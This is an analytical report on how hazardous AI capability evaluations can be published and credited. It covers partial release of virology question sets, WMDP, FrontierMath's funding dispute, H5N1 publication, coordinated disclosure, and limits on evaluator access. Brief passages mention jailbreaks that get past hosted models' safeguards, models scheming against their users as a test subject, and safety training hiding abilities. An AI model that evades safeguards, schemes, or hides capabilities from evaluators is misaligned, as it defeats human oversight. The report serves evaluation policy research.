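At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way for 100 questions and 6 for all 300. Readers would therefore need to see a larger gap between two models on the public test than on the full test to be confident that one was better.

The 100 questions may also misrepresent the full set. A model that answers 70% of them correctly but only 40% of the withheld hazardous ones would score 50% overall. The team can report the lower figures, but readers cannot check them.

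A small public sample can represent a larger test if the test's makers can choose the sample freely. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of language models' reliability, has 544 prompts, of which 112 are public. Its makers sorted the prompts by topic and difficulty, then picked those that best separated strong models from weak ones. Model rankings on the sample and the full set had a correlation of 0.97, though part of that agreement is automatic because the full set includes the sample. More importantly, the virology team can't choose its sample this way, because the advisers decide, based on hazard, which questions are public.

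This also makes the 200 private questions a poor check for contamination. If a model does better on the public questions, it may have seen them in training, or the private questions may be harder because they are the hazardous ones. To tell these explanations apart, the team could hold back 20 of the harmless questions at random. But with 80 harmless questions public and 20 private, the gap in scores would have to reach about 25 percentage points to stand out from chance.

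Credentialed access would let other researchers use all 300 questions. The team could reasonably argue that a check is necessary for the public good, but it would be harder to meet the condition that access be open to a large section of the public. PhysioNet's check works because the main worry is that honest users will mishandle patients' data, and training can reduce that risk. An attacker could complete the same training. A check strict enough to stop attackers would have to screen people by identity and motive, and it would probably exclude most of the public.

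A team with a three-year grant also can't easily guarantee that someone will still be vetting applicants in ten years. During review, NeurIPS suggests that authors create an account with access to the data and pass the login to the anonymous reviewers. The team would then be giving hazardous questions to people it couldn't vet. NeurIPS does forbid reviewers in this track to use language models, which should reduce the risk of a leak through a chatbot.

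A methods paper without data could explain how the team recruited virologists, checked their answers and measured human performance. The questions would stay private and other groups could copy the procedure, but they couldn't run the test, so the paper would probably attract fewer citations. Readers couldn't check the result policymakers most want to know, such as whether a model outperforms virologists. If reviewers required a demonstration with public data, as the 2025 rules did, the team would have to release the 100 harmless questions after all.

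The partial release is the most realistic choice, and the team could still run the private questions for AI companies or government institutes. But a team that knew the rules in advance might instead write 300 harmless questions. If every question takes the same work to write, the team could then publish three times as many as in the partial release. The rules could therefore discourage people from writing hazardous questions, and this wouldn't show up in any record of rejected papers. How much this matters depends on whether harmless questions can substitute for hazardous ones.

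### WMDP: publish the harmless neighbours

Li and colleagues designed WMDP on the assumption that questions about related knowledge can indicate whether a model has the most dangerous knowledge. To avoid asking about that knowledge directly, they wrote questions about things that come before it, resemble it or form part of it. For example, they asked about research that makes viruses more transmissible because someone trying to design a new virus would probably need to understand it. The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions and cost more than $200,000.

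The team then screened the questions for hazards and immediately removed any that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. Lawyers helped assess whether publication would comply with American export controls, which restrict the spread of some technical information as well as goods.

Li and colleagues kept 122 sensitive biology questions that they had removed from WMDP and used them to test whether the public questions were a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. They gave both sets of questions to two models, before and after applying their method for removing hazardous knowledge. Each model's accuracy was similar on the two sets both times, and they concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy.

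That result is encouraging for teams that can publish only harmless questions, but the test was small. The two models were the strongest open ones of their size in early 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. The test also covered multiple-choice knowledge, and results might differ for practical troubleshooting. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Some of the biology questions also cover information that a low-skilled person could readily find online. Questions chosen partly because their answers are easy to find may reveal little about how much more a model helps than a search engine does.

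WMDP would easily fit the current NeurIPS rules because its public part is clearly the main contribution. WMDP lost only a small share of its work to secrecy, whereas the virology team would lose two-thirds.

### Humanity's Last Exam: a private set to catch memorisation

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published 2,500 very hard academic questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* and kept another set private. If a model does much better on the public questions than the private ones, its developer may have trained it on the public ones or tuned it to suit them. The organisers banned questions about weapons of mass destruction, so the secrecy protects the test's scores and has little to do with information hazards.

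The project also shows how well academic credit can attract contributors when a test is mostly public. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed. Only the best 550 questions could win money from the $500,000 prize fund, but everyone else with an accepted question got co-authorship. Developers of a secret test can pay contributors, but it is harder for them to promise a place on a widely cited paper.

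In January 2026 *Nature* published the test as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. A leading journal will evidently publish a benchmark with some private questions. But this benchmark had 2,500 public questions, so its publication is weak evidence of how *Nature* would treat one with most of its questions hidden.

### FrontierMath: private, but not from everyone

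The research organisation Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 problems in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. Those 12 could hardly be the main contribution of a NeurIPS paper. Mathematics problems pose no information hazard, but Epoch AI keeps the rest private to stop AI companies from training on them.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only after the announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. A contractor for Epoch AI complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role (Fortune, 2025). Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions.

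Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which it owned, and Epoch AI couldn't share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor. In a reply to the original complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI should have "negotiated harder" for openness. But the contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that some AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted it should have done this more systematically.

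Besiroglu's apology mentioned a hold-out set that OpenAI hadn't seen. According to Epoch AI's clarification, that set of 50 problems was still being finalised, and OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions. When OpenAI announced o3's score, outsiders therefore had no result from a completed hold-out set to compare it with.

Epoch AI later strengthened the separation for its hardest group of problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20 entirely. Over several attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). The hold-out set made it possible to check whether OpenAI's access raised the score. The results show no sign that it did, but eight solved problems are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and one group may have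 been harder than the other.

Keeping problems private may also have let mistakes survive longer. In June 2026, about a year and a half after FrontierMath appeared, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. The difficulty of the problems probably contributed too, since a typical one takes a specialist several hours and few people could check it even if it were public. But Phan and colleagues could invite anyone to report faults in their public questions, which Epoch AI could not do without exposing the test.

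The funding dispute shows why conferences distrust private data. A test can be hidden from independent researchers while the company with the strongest interest in a high score has access to it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions to a newer set of unsolved problems, and promises every buyer the same terms, with no exclusive deals. A dangerous capability test could offer similar terms to vetted developers, so that no company gains an advantage by paying.

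### How a security conference and a journal differ

The USENIX Security conference has expected authors to share their data and code since 2025. Those who can't share something have to explain why in the paper. *Nature* also makes access to data and code a condition of publication, but authors can disclose restrictions to the editors when they submit and to readers in the paper. Its editors can consult biosecurity specialists about whether the work is too dangerous to publish.

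Both venues therefore let authors argue for withholding data, whereas NeurIPS lets them do so only for code. The virology team could submit a paper about all 300 questions to either one and ask to keep 200 of them private. Either might still reject the paper, because a virology test is an odd fit for a security conference and *Nature* rejects most submissions.

### What is excluded and what only loses credit

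The NeurIPS rules exclude a new dataset if its value lies mainly in the part that its makers can't release. They therefore exclude FrontierMath in its present form, and a virology test with only a few questions harmless enough to release. They probably also exclude a test whose makers vet each applicant, as VCT's do, because the organisations that qualify are not a large section of the public. A secret collection of working cyberattacks would also be excluded until its makers could release it.

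Researchers who can publish a substantial part of an evaluation lose some credit but still get a paper. WMDP left out 122 biology questions and was still a major paper, while the virology team could publish a respectable benchmark that represented a third of its effort. Laboratory trials and red-teaming lose the least credit, because reviewers can judge the design and results without seeing every hazardous detail. Academics who want to study dangerous biology and publish at NeurIPS therefore have a reason to prefer a trial to a question set, although the trial is likely to cost much more.

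The rules leave one common case unclear. A university researcher might get permission to use VCT, run it on a new model and write up the results. The paper introduces no data, so the hosting rules don't apply. But NeurIPS also tells reviewers that the claims in an audit or empirical analysis must be independently verifiable, and reviewers couldn't see VCT's questions. NeurIPS's published advice on reusing other people's data covers only public datasets, so the reviewers and their area chair would probably decide.

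## How have other fields reviewed work they could not publish?

NeurIPS won't publish a dataset that its makers can't release, but people in other fields have long had to review secret work. American weapons scientists have had closed journals and conferences for decades. In 2011, US officials tried to restrict two alarming bird-flu papers to selected readers, but backed down within months. Software security researchers routinely keep a flaw secret for a while, then publish it and get credit for finding it.

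### A closed version of science

During the Cold War, scientists at the US national laboratories accepted secrecy for practical and patriotic reasons. *Secret Science* (Westwick 2000) describes how they and their managers worked within a "classified community" that had its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. A physicist with a security clearance could present a result to other specialists, answer their objections and earn a reputation among them without outsiders hearing about it. *Removing Knowledge* (Galison 2004) estimates that the classified literature is at least as large as the open literature and probably much larger, though nobody can count it.

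From 1969, the US defence department published classified research in the *Journal of Defense Research*. Rosenbaum (1985), who led a review of the journal, circulated a memorandum that listed two purposes for it, letting selected readers see refereed results and preserving those results for later researchers. The review concluded that the journal was "mission essential" and not an unacceptable security risk, according to The Black Vault's *Journal of Defense Research*, an online collection of released documents. The reviewers were not outsiders, since they advised the department that published the journal.

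The department now has a quarterly, peer-reviewed Journal of DoD Research and Engineering. It takes classified research and "controlled unclassified" research, which the government restricts but does not classify. DTIC, the department's technical information centre, publishes the journal and must approve each user's registration. Readers across the US government sign in with official identity cards, and authors send classified papers over a separate secure network. AIAA, a society of aerospace engineers, invited speakers at its 2024 defence forum to submit papers to the journal. Its *Proceedings and Journal Articles* puts the journal's distribution at more than 65,000 users.

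A closed journal can therefore give an author many readers, though the classified papers presumably reach fewer of them. But circulating a hazardous virology test that widely would be risky.

Scientists who do secret work also get credit for it only from the people allowed to read it. In an account hosted by LASG, a disarmament organisation, many scientists at the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories said that classified work had cut them off from mainstream research. Some academics refused to send them drafts of papers, and one scientist's doctoral adviser had warned him that he would be "lost forever from civilization". The lack of outside credit matters less to people who spend their whole careers at a weapons laboratory, where colleagues and managers can read their work, but it would matter a great deal to a young virologist who spent two years on a secret test and then applied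 for a university job.

Some secret work eventually became public. *Secret science* (Manley, 1950) explains that scientists who understood physics refereed the atomic energy programme's decisions about what to declassify. Authors had to wait while what Manley called "complex machinery" processed their papers, but they had a way to get public credit for work that had been credited only in secret.

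### Two papers on bird flu

By May 2012, the H5N1 bird-flu virus had killed 357 of the 604 people with confirmed infections, nearly all of whom had caught it from poultry. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for the US Congress, describes what happened when two teams made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted to *Nature*.

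In autumn 2011, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the manuscripts. The board thought people should know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, but worried that the details would help someone make such a virus. For the first time, it recommended publishing conclusions without the methods and data needed to repeat the experiments. It also urged the government to create a secure way to share the missing details with people who needed them for public health.

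The compromise was fairly generous to the two teams, who would have kept public credit for the discovery, and other flu specialists could still have checked the methods. But the plan depended on the journals' cooperation, because the health department had no power over publishers and had already failed once to sway a publisher over a worrying paper. The editors agreed to wait, but they would consider leaving out the details only if the government found a way to share them.

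### Why selected readers never got the details

The first obstacle was export control, the body of law that restricts the spread of technology with military uses. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that basic research is normally exempt, but only if scientists share it openly. Once the two teams agreed to limit access, they lost the exemption, and both American and Dutch controls applied. When the board met again in March 2012, foreign experts needed special licences to read the revised papers. They saw only paper copies, which they had to hand back.

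Restricting access to the results could also have upset the countries that supply flu samples. Under an international agreement, laboratories get access to virus samples and the countries that provide them share in the benefits of the research. Gottron and Shea point out that some countries might have responded to restrictions by sharing fewer viruses. In February 2012, a panel convened by the World Health Organization saw legal complications in restricting the results and recommended full publication.

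Nobody had settled who would choose the readers, either. A proposal published at the time by CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, called for an international committee to choose them, with legal safeguards and authority binding on every country. Because this would take time to set up, the proposal also called for a temporary committee under a global health organisation.

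Philip Campbell, *Nature*'s editor, later listed similar difficulties for the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). He asked who would hold the data, who would decide who could see it, and how anything could stay confidential once it had reached a university. *Nature* decided in 2012 not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers in future. Campbell also worried that young scientists would be discouraged from entering the field if they doubted they could publish and get credit.

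### How the board changed its mind

On 30 March 2012, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives several reasons. The researchers had clarified their results, and the majority no longer believed the mutations produced a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations might help health officials monitor the virus in the wild. The majority also feared that withholding the details would damage international cooperation.

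The six dissenters read the same revised paper but thought that Fouchier's viruses looked as harmful as the original strain and that the paper would soon help someone misuse them. They also doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the mutations. Flu experts and security specialists were still split after two days of meeting with the authors, so a conference reviewer working alone would have little chance of settling such a question.

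It is harder to tell how much the lack of a sharing system influenced the vote. Board member Michael Imperiale told NPR, in the story that GBH republished, that officials had said such a system "wouldn't be possible", which left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) describes a softer message, that the government hadn't yet found a system but was still looking. Either way, the board had no working alternative to full publication when it voted, and both sides said one was badly needed.

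*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. Fouchier's appeared in *Science* in June, after a further delay over Dutch export controls.

### From checking papers to checking proposals

The policies that followed put most of the scrutiny at an earlier stage. In March 2012, the US government told agencies to look for dangerous experiments among the projects they funded. It gave universities a larger role in 2014, added guidance on potential pandemic viruses in 2017 and combined the rules in 2024. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced all of these that July.

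The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly defined as work that makes a biological agent more harmful in ways that could have serious consequences for society. An independent body must review any project that might meet this definition before an agency can fund it, and should finish within 90 days if possible. Universities that propose such work must have their own committee of at least five qualified people with no conflict of interest. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the wording is too vague.

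The policy is much more lenient about publication. It suggests, but doesn't require, that journals consider a stricter review than usual for risky papers. A safety plan for a funded project can include telling a journal about the risks before submission, so researchers may learn early that a paper will be difficult to publish. The policy doesn't apply to most dangerous capability evaluations, because the ban doesn't cover purely computational work unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. A university could therefore write hazardous questions for a language model without going through any of these checks.

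Journals rarely reject papers for being dangerous. *Nature* sought a technical assessment of six worrying papers in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none of them because of the risk. The National Academies cite a 2012 survey of 127 chief editors of life-science journals. Only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review, and none had ever refused a paper on biosecurity grounds. Dangerous papers may be very rare, or editors may not recognise them. Imperiale thought that neither editors nor reviewers had the training to recognise them.

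### Software flaws: secrecy with a deadline

Software security researchers have a more successful arrangement called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and says when they intend to publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a policy in 2021 of giving makers 90 days to produce a fix. The team publishes even if the maker misses the deadline, but normally waits another 30 days for users to install a fix that arrives on time.

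The deadline prevents a company from suppressing an embarrassing discovery, and the finder usually still gets full credit, though later. The public notice about a flaw often names the person who reported it, and an academic can then present the details at a conference. In 2017, several teams independently discovered Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in computer processors that could let one program read another's secret data. They told the manufacturers and kept quiet until January 2018. The announcement credited each team, the research appeared at two leading security conferences, and the months of secrecy did the researchers' careers no obvious harm.

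Delay works less well if the fix is slow. In 2012, three European academics told a chip manufacturer about weaknesses in a device that stops thieves from starting cars. They planned to present their paper at USENIX Security in August 2013, but Volkswagen obtained a court order in England that blocked it, and the paper didn't come out until 2015, with one sentence removed. Car owners can't download a new chip, so a 90-day delay would have done little to protect them. The two-year wait was hard on the researchers, and the manufacturer had an interest in prolonging it.

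The same reasoning suggests which parts of a dangerous capability evaluation could follow this model.

| What the evaluator has found | Who could remove the danger | Would a delay of a few months help? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a web browser | The browser's maker | Usually |
| A way past the safeguards of a model that a company hosts | The company | Often, though the trick may work on other models |
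| A way past the safeguards of a model that people have already downloaded | Nobody, for existing copies | Very little |
| Expert-checked answers on handling a dangerous virus | Nobody | No |

Biologists have also considered delaying publication. NSABB suggested that it might be right to hold back a flu finding until countermeasures were effective and widely available. For a particular strain, that could mean waiting years for a vaccine, with no guarantee of getting one. General troubleshooting advice has no such countermeasure, so publishing it after a fixed delay would still release the hazard, and with an open-ended delay the author might never get public credit.

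### Errors and patrons

Critics of closed review argue that it protects mistakes and the officials who funded them. A well-known example comes from Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In December 1983, the physicist Edward Teller wrote to President Reagan's science adviser with a glowing account of progress on the X-ray laser, a proposed missile defence powered by a nuclear explosion. Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, thought the letter was badly misleading and drafted a correction, but the director wouldn't let him send it. Woodruff gave up his post in 1985, and the dispute became public only later.

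The X-ray laser drew technical criticism despite its secrecy. Scientists with clearances at Los Alamos, a rival laboratory, questioned whether the instruments had made the laser appear brighter than it was. But officials who heard only the optimistic version had no independent literature to consult. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* counts this among the general harms of secrecy, since people make wrong decisions when others keep relevant information from them.

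The bird-flu review had a milder conflict of interest. The health department had paid for the experiments through NIH, and it oversaw the board that advised on publishing them. Michael Osterholm, a dissenting member, complained to NIH afterwards that a flawed process had led to flawed decisions, and NIH replied. Some of the evidence came from a classified briefing and unpublished data, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

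Closed groups can also exaggerate a danger. The National Academies mention two earlier papers that had caused alarm, one on mousepox and one on botulinum toxin in the milk supply. Some people argue that both were less useful for causing harm than they had seemed, and that this was discovered only because a wide range of specialists could read them. Keeping a test secret may protect the public from a real hazard, but it may also prevent others from correcting an evaluator's mistaken belief that the hazard exists.

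### What a secret evaluation would need

A closed review of the university team's 200 virology questions, which are too hazardous to publish, would need virologists who could pass a security check, had not helped to write the questions, and understood how language models are scored. Few people would qualify. Tim Stearns, a Stanford biologist, told the National Academies that relatively few working scientists could assess dual-use research at all, and reviewers of this test would also need to understand AI. Many of the best candidates would be foreign nationals, who might need the same sort of licences as the experts who read the flu papers. Government institutes that test AI systems could help by employing some of these people, but the team would still want reviewers from more than one institution, since Livermore received useful criticism from a rival laboratory.

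The team would also need credit that outsiders could recognise. The weapons laboratories could manage without this because the people who decided on promotions had clearances, which a university hiring committee lacks. Software security partly solves the problem with public notices, which can identify a discovery and its finder before anyone releases the details. Reviewers of a secret virology test could publish the authors' names, a short description of the test and their own verdict on its answer key. A committee might give that less weight than a paper, but it would be better than a gap in a CV.

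If the team is hiding a test question only to prevent contamination, it can publish it once a harder test has replaced it, and outsiders can then check the old results. But a hazardous question may remain hazardous long after every model can answer it. The team could ask a panel to reconsider releasing such questions every few years, as scientists did with atomic research, but it couldn't promise a young contributor that the work would ever become public.

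## Who makes these evaluations now, and is academic credit what limits them?

Dangerous capability evaluations account for roughly one in a thousand papers at the leading machine-learning conferences. AI companies, non-profits and governments make many others that never become conference papers. Most people who do this work don't depend on academic credit. They complain of short deadlines, poor access to models and high costs, which better academic rewards would not fix.

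### Counting the papers

A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. The annual number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999, or 8.3% of their papers.

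The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects. It put only 55 papers under dangerous capability evaluations and three under biological risk, compared with 286 under red-teaming and 657 under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Interpretability suits academics because they can study a small, free model and publish every detail. It also doesn't require virologists or a company's permission, so the difference in paper counts doesn't show that academic credit is the cause.

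The figure of 55 is probably too low. The classifier gave each paper only one subject, so it may have filed WMDP, which also introduced a safety method, under safeguards. The count's yearly totals also look too small to include NeurIPS's Datasets and Benchmarks track, which accepted 1,616 papers from 2021 to 2025. If one in fifty of those were a dangerous capability evaluation, the total would rise to 87, which is still fewer than two papers in every thousand.

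Newcomers account for most of the growth in safety papers. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the count's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full texts did (another 45 had no full text available). Academics have entered AI safety despite whatever keeps them away from dangerous capability evaluations.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* found more papers with a different method, following citations from about 350 known papers to reach a total of nearly 4,000. Its author, a newcomer to the field, thinks most of them come from people "playing the university/academic game" of publishing novel papers that other academics will cite. That states the credit explanation bluntly, but we can't tell from a database of papers why people wrote them.

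### Companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. It attributed 795 to six American universities and 383 to five companies. When it divided each paper among its authors' institutions, safety and reliability made up about 12% of the universities' research on generative AI and 16% of the companies'.

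The companies' papers attract far more attention, averaging 78 citations across all generative AI research, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities.

These figures are weak evidence about dangerous capability evaluations in particular. Strauss and colleagues' testing category includes every kind of benchmark and audit. They left out non-profits, governments, and system cards, where companies report most of their dangerous capability results.

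The shortage that worries Strauss and colleagues is in research on high-stakes uses and harms after release, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with these topics, which Strauss and colleagues partly blame on a preoccupation with existential risk. Someone who shares their priorities could accept every number here and still think dangerous capabilities get enough attention.

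Counting papers can't establish a shortage of tests, because one good test can serve many users, as VCT does. Complaints from people who need the tests are better evidence. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, wrote in a call for proposals that existing tests of catastrophic risks were inadequate and that some were already too easy.

### Who makes the tests in each domain

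Developers do most of the testing that appears in system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from the developers they were helping to evaluate. The study covers all kinds of evaluation and includes only what companies disclose.

In biology, academics mostly contribute to tests that someone else runs. Virologists wrote VCT's questions, but SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety organised the project. SecureBio now has contracts to write biological tests for the American government and the European Commission (SecureBio, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute has its own private questions. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* reports that the institute gave five models more than 600 expert-written questions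 on chemistry and biology.

Universities have a much larger role in cybersecurity. Stanford researchers led Cybench, a New York University team led NYU CTF Bench, and a University of Illinois team led CVE-Bench. The British and American government institutes used Cybench when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, so a benchmark can lead to an academic paper and also be useful to governments.

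Non-profits are prominent in testing autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human help. METR built RE-Bench and a collection of other tasks, and Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models scheme against their users. Universities have produced influential tests of agents in general, such as Princeton's SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. These university tests measure useful skills that a dangerous agent would also need.

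The boundaries between these groups are loose. Google DeepMind has an author on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The UK AI Security Institute presented ten papers at one conference, according to its *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025), but papers show only part of what it does. It began testing models in November 2023. Its first public analysis of trends across those tests, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drew on two years of work.

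The balance is different in research on AI's social effects, where outsiders do more of the work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 reports from developers with 248 outside sources, on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. Outsiders can study bias in a released model, and they can publish the whole test. Either freedom could explain the difference.

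### Getting access to a model

A university team can build a question set without any company's help, but needs the developer's permission to run it on an unreleased model.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the responses, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal calculations and train it further, which can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. White-box access lets them see all of the model's internal workings. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. Researchers who have to wait for the public release are worse off, because safeguards may hide what the model can do and usage limits may prevent them from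 collecting enough results.

Outside evaluators also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed, and report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week.

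By July 2026, some testers were getting days to test a model instead of the weeks they once had, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap.

Such limits affect long tasks most. If a shared connection allows one attempt at a time and each attempt takes eight hours, as the human attempts at RE-Bench did, a full week allows 21 attempts, or three at each of RE-Bench's seven tasks. A model could answer all of VCT's questions in far less time. Short windows therefore favour quick, automatically scored tests, which are also the kind conferences have tended to accept.

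Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that these problems arise because the arrangement is voluntary. Companies choose whom to let in, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Strauss and colleagues say that universities' partnerships with AI companies typically require the company's approval before publication, so academics who get access may still be unable to publish their results.

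Access has improved for a few organisations. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its release, a complaint Apollo Research makes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI announced that outside groups could assess models during training. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partners and set no terms. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the access fell short of the employee level the company's chief executive had promised.

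According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw. A delay of a few months would do little harm to a non-profit's staff, but it could make a doctoral student miss a conference deadline.

### Flaws, computing and experts

Some of the most useful tests are too expensive for an ordinary research group. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

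Forty of these flaws, the number in CVE-Bench, would cost $2 million to $4 million, not counting the cost of building the test. CVE-Bench avoids this expense by using flaws that are already public. The second version of ExploitBench avoids it by using newly published flaws, but it needs a fresh set for each new model. The high price therefore applies only to an especially demanding design, a test that uses secret flaws. Keeping a flaw secret for a test also leaves the software's users exposed.

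Computing costs affect everyone who runs long tests. Axios reports that larger security benchmarks are becoming prohibitively expensive as they use more computing power. A company can run such a test on its own machines, while an academic needs a grant or free access to the model.

Experts' time is a bigger obstacle in biology. A company can pay a virologist by the hour, but a university researcher with a small grant may have little to offer except co-authorship. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that even the going rate may be too low, because a good test benefits many people who don't pay for it. It recommends public institutes with programmes to recruit and pay leading specialists.

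Pay also draws people out of universities. Strauss and colleagues observe that AI experts constantly move to company laboratories and back. It is hard to tell how much credit affects these moves, because a researcher who leaves for a company usually gets a higher salary, better access to models and less pressure to publish, all at once.

### Legal risk and approval

AI companies generally forbid customers from using their models to get help with weapons or cyberattacks. A researcher who tests for such help without permission may lose access to the model and could face legal action. This risk falls mainly on independent researchers, including academics, because evaluators with contracts already have some protection. Strauss and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protections for researchers who investigate AI systems in good faith. Publication also has legal risks. WMDP's makers, for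 example, had to consider export controls.

A laboratory trial with volunteers needs approval from an ethics board and often from a biosafety committee. Universities already have both, whereas a small non-profit may have to find outside help. The need for approval may help explain why laboratory trials are rare, but it can't explain a lack of hazardous question sets, which involve no laboratory work. Nobody seems to have counted how many trials these approvals have delayed or stopped.

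Most of these obstacles affect people outside universities too, but at different stages of the work.

| Obstacle | Building a new test | Running it on a new model | Does it affect non-academics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little academic credit | Discourages secret or slow tests | Discourages repeats | Only those who want an academic career |
| Poor access before release | Minor | Severe | Yes, except the developer |
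| Cost of computing | Moderate | Severe for long tasks | Yes |
| Cost of experts | Severe in biology | Minor, except for red-teaming and trials | Yes |
| Legal risk | Moderate | Severe without permission | Less so under contract |
| Ethics and biosafety approval | Severe for laboratory trials | Severe for repeat trials | Yes |

Academic credit more plausibly explains why universities don't build certain evaluations than why outsiders don't run them. Even if hiring committees began to reward repeated tests, an academic would still have no way to test an unreleased model.

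### Paying for tests directly

Some funders pay for evaluations as a service or a public good. This funding partly tests the claim that a lack of academic credit limits the supply of evaluations. If people build them when paid to, the lack of credit can't be an absolute barrier.

| Funder | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, call open until April 2025 | Harder tests of AI agents, better methods and better access | $200,000 to $5 million per grant |
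| UK AI Security Institute, 2024 to 2025 | Tests of autonomous agents | £3,000 to £15,000 per successful task |
| European Commission, 2025 tender | Tests and monitoring for its AI Office | €9.08 million in total |

Open Philanthropy's criteria differ from a conference reviewer's. It asked for tests relevant to a specific catastrophic threat, with good construct validity and tasks that might take a leading expert days. It also wanted private questions kept out of the published benchmark, and it didn't list novelty as a criterion. Academics, non-profits, companies and people who wanted to found a new organisation could all apply.

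An earlier call, from November 2023, funded Cybench, METR's tasks and LAB-Bench (a set of biology research problems). Governments used all three in pre-release testing. Cybench also became an ICLR paper, so direct funding and academic credit can support the same project.

The UK AI Security Institute offered a bounty of £100 to £200 per hour of development for tasks that met its standards. A postdoctoral researcher on, say, £42,000 a year earns about £25 an hour, so the bounty paid four to eight times as much. The institute extended the deadline because of "higher-than-expected interest". This suggests that many people will at least propose a test for money, though proposing a test is easier than building a good one.

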